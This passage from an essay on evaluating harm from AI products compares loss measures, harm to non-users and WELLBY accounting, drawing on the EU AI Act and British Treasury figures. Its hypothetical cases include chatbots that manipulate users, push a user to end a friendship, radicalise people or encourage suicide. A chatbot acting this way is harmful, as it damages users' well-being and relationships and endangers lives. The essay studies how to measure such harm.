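A has the higher average loss, but B has the larger share of users with a severe loss. B's priority-weighted loss is slightly higher than A's if B harms lonely users, but clearly lower if it harms happier ones. The other two measures are the same in both cases.

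Each measure has a weakness. The average doesn't show who loses. The threshold measure leaves out every loss below the threshold, so a product that lowered all million ratings by 0.9 would score zero. The priority-weighted loss depends on a formula the evaluator has to choose, because no experiment can determine it. If the evaluator uses logarithms instead of square roots, which gives the worst-off even more weight, B's score with lonely users becomes almost twice A's.

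The measures also need different evidence. A randomised trial can estimate the average loss, and the priority-weighted loss if researchers compare the average square root of the ratings in each group. But it can usually only put limits on the share of people who lose at least one point. Evaluators who want a threshold measure that a trial can estimate could compare the share of people who end up below 3 with and without the product. For B, that share would be 2 percentage points higher with the product if B harms the lonely users, and the same if it harms the happier ones.

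Vulnerability affects these comparisons in two ways. Lonely users may lose more points than others from the same conversation, which a trial can test. Whether each point they lose also matters more, because they had fewer to begin with, is a value judgement. The European Commission doesn't separate these two effects when it says that a lesser harm may be significant for children or people with disabilities. An evaluator should report the points lost before applying any weights, so that readers can apply their own.

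### People who never used the system

The old friend in the camera case has perhaps never opened the chatbot, but has lost a friendship because of it. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act counts this kind of loss, because it covers significant harm to another person or group as well as to the person whose behaviour the system distorted. The European Commission gives further examples for Article 5(1)(b), including violence by people a chatbot has radicalised and the cost of health care for children with long-term problems. EU consumer law would give the friend little protection, because the friend made no transactional decision.

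Surveys of users miss such losses. Suppose a broken friendship lowers the friend's life satisfaction by 0.6 points but the user's by only 0.2, because the user has the chatbot for company. An evaluator who surveys only users will find a quarter of the harm. Asking friends directly helps, but some will have moved away or won't want to answer. Evaluators can also assign whole towns or colleges, instead of individuals, to different versions of a product and then survey everyone there. This would also detect harm to people who feel left out because they don't use the product. It requires many towns or colleges, since a few unusual ones could distort the result.

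Some losses to outsiders don't belong in the total. If a chatbot helps Tonya stay away from her abusive partner, the partner may be lonelier and less satisfied with life. For the purposes of law, Feinberg counted a setback to someone's interests as a harm only if it also wronged that person. Tonya does not wrong her partner by leaving, so the partner's loss would not count. The old friend's case is less clear, because people are generally free to end friendships. If the friend has a complaint, it is probably against the company whose chatbot encouraged the break rather than the user.

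### Well-being-adjusted life years

To compare lost sleep, lost money and lost friends, an evaluator needs a common unit. One candidate is the well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. It resembles the quality-adjusted life year that health economists use to compare treatments, but covers more than health. The total loss is

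$$W = \sum_i \sum_t \left(s_{it}-s_{it}'\right)$$

where $s_{it}$ is person $i$'s life satisfaction in year $t$ without the product and $s_{it}'$ is their satisfaction with it.

Over one year, feed A causes a loss of 100,000 WELLBYs (0.1 × 1,000,000) and chatbot B a loss of 60,000 (3 × 20,000). Duration also affects the total. If A's users recover as soon as they stop using it, but B's users remain 3 points lower for a second year, B's total rises to 120,000 and it does more harm than A. An irreversible loss keeps adding to the total for the rest of a person's life.

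In its 2021 guidance on well-being, the British Treasury values a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At the central value, A's first year costs society £1.3 billion. A government could compare that figure with the cost of regulating A, which it could not do with a score for emotional dependence.

One objection is that adding up points assumes that a fall from 4 to 3 is as bad as a fall from 8 to 7, and that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that such answers show only which level of happiness is higher, not by how much, and that stretching some parts of the scale can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. Defenders reply that people seem to treat the steps as roughly equal. That would support using WELLBYs for rough comparisons, but not for choosing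 between products whose totals are close.

Death is harder to measure in WELLBYs. Suppose a chatbot encourages the suicide of someone who would otherwise have lived another 40 years at a life satisfaction of 7. The loss is 280 WELLBYs if being dead is equivalent to a score of 0, but 200 if it is equivalent to a score of 2. The second assumption implies that living at 1 is worse than being dead, which many people who rate their lives at 1 would dispute.

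WELLBYs also have the weaknesses of life satisfaction as a measure. If manipulation doesn't change someone's rating, the process harm counts as zero WELLBYs, so an evaluator who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself would have to record it separately.

The most practical problem is that a very small error per user becomes very large when multiplied by the number of people who use a large product. Stray and colleagues could measure the effect of altered feeds on well-being after six months with a standard error of about 0.02 standard deviations. If an evaluator measured life satisfaction as precisely, and its standard deviation were 2 points, the standard error would be 0.04 points. Across a platform's 100 million users, that amounts to four million WELLBYs a year, worth £52 billion by the Treasury's figure. A trial that found no effect would therefore be compatible with a loss or a gain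 of that size. Measurement error matters less when a grave harm affects a small group. With 20,000 users at risk, even an error of half a point in their average loss amounts to only 10,000 WELLBYs.
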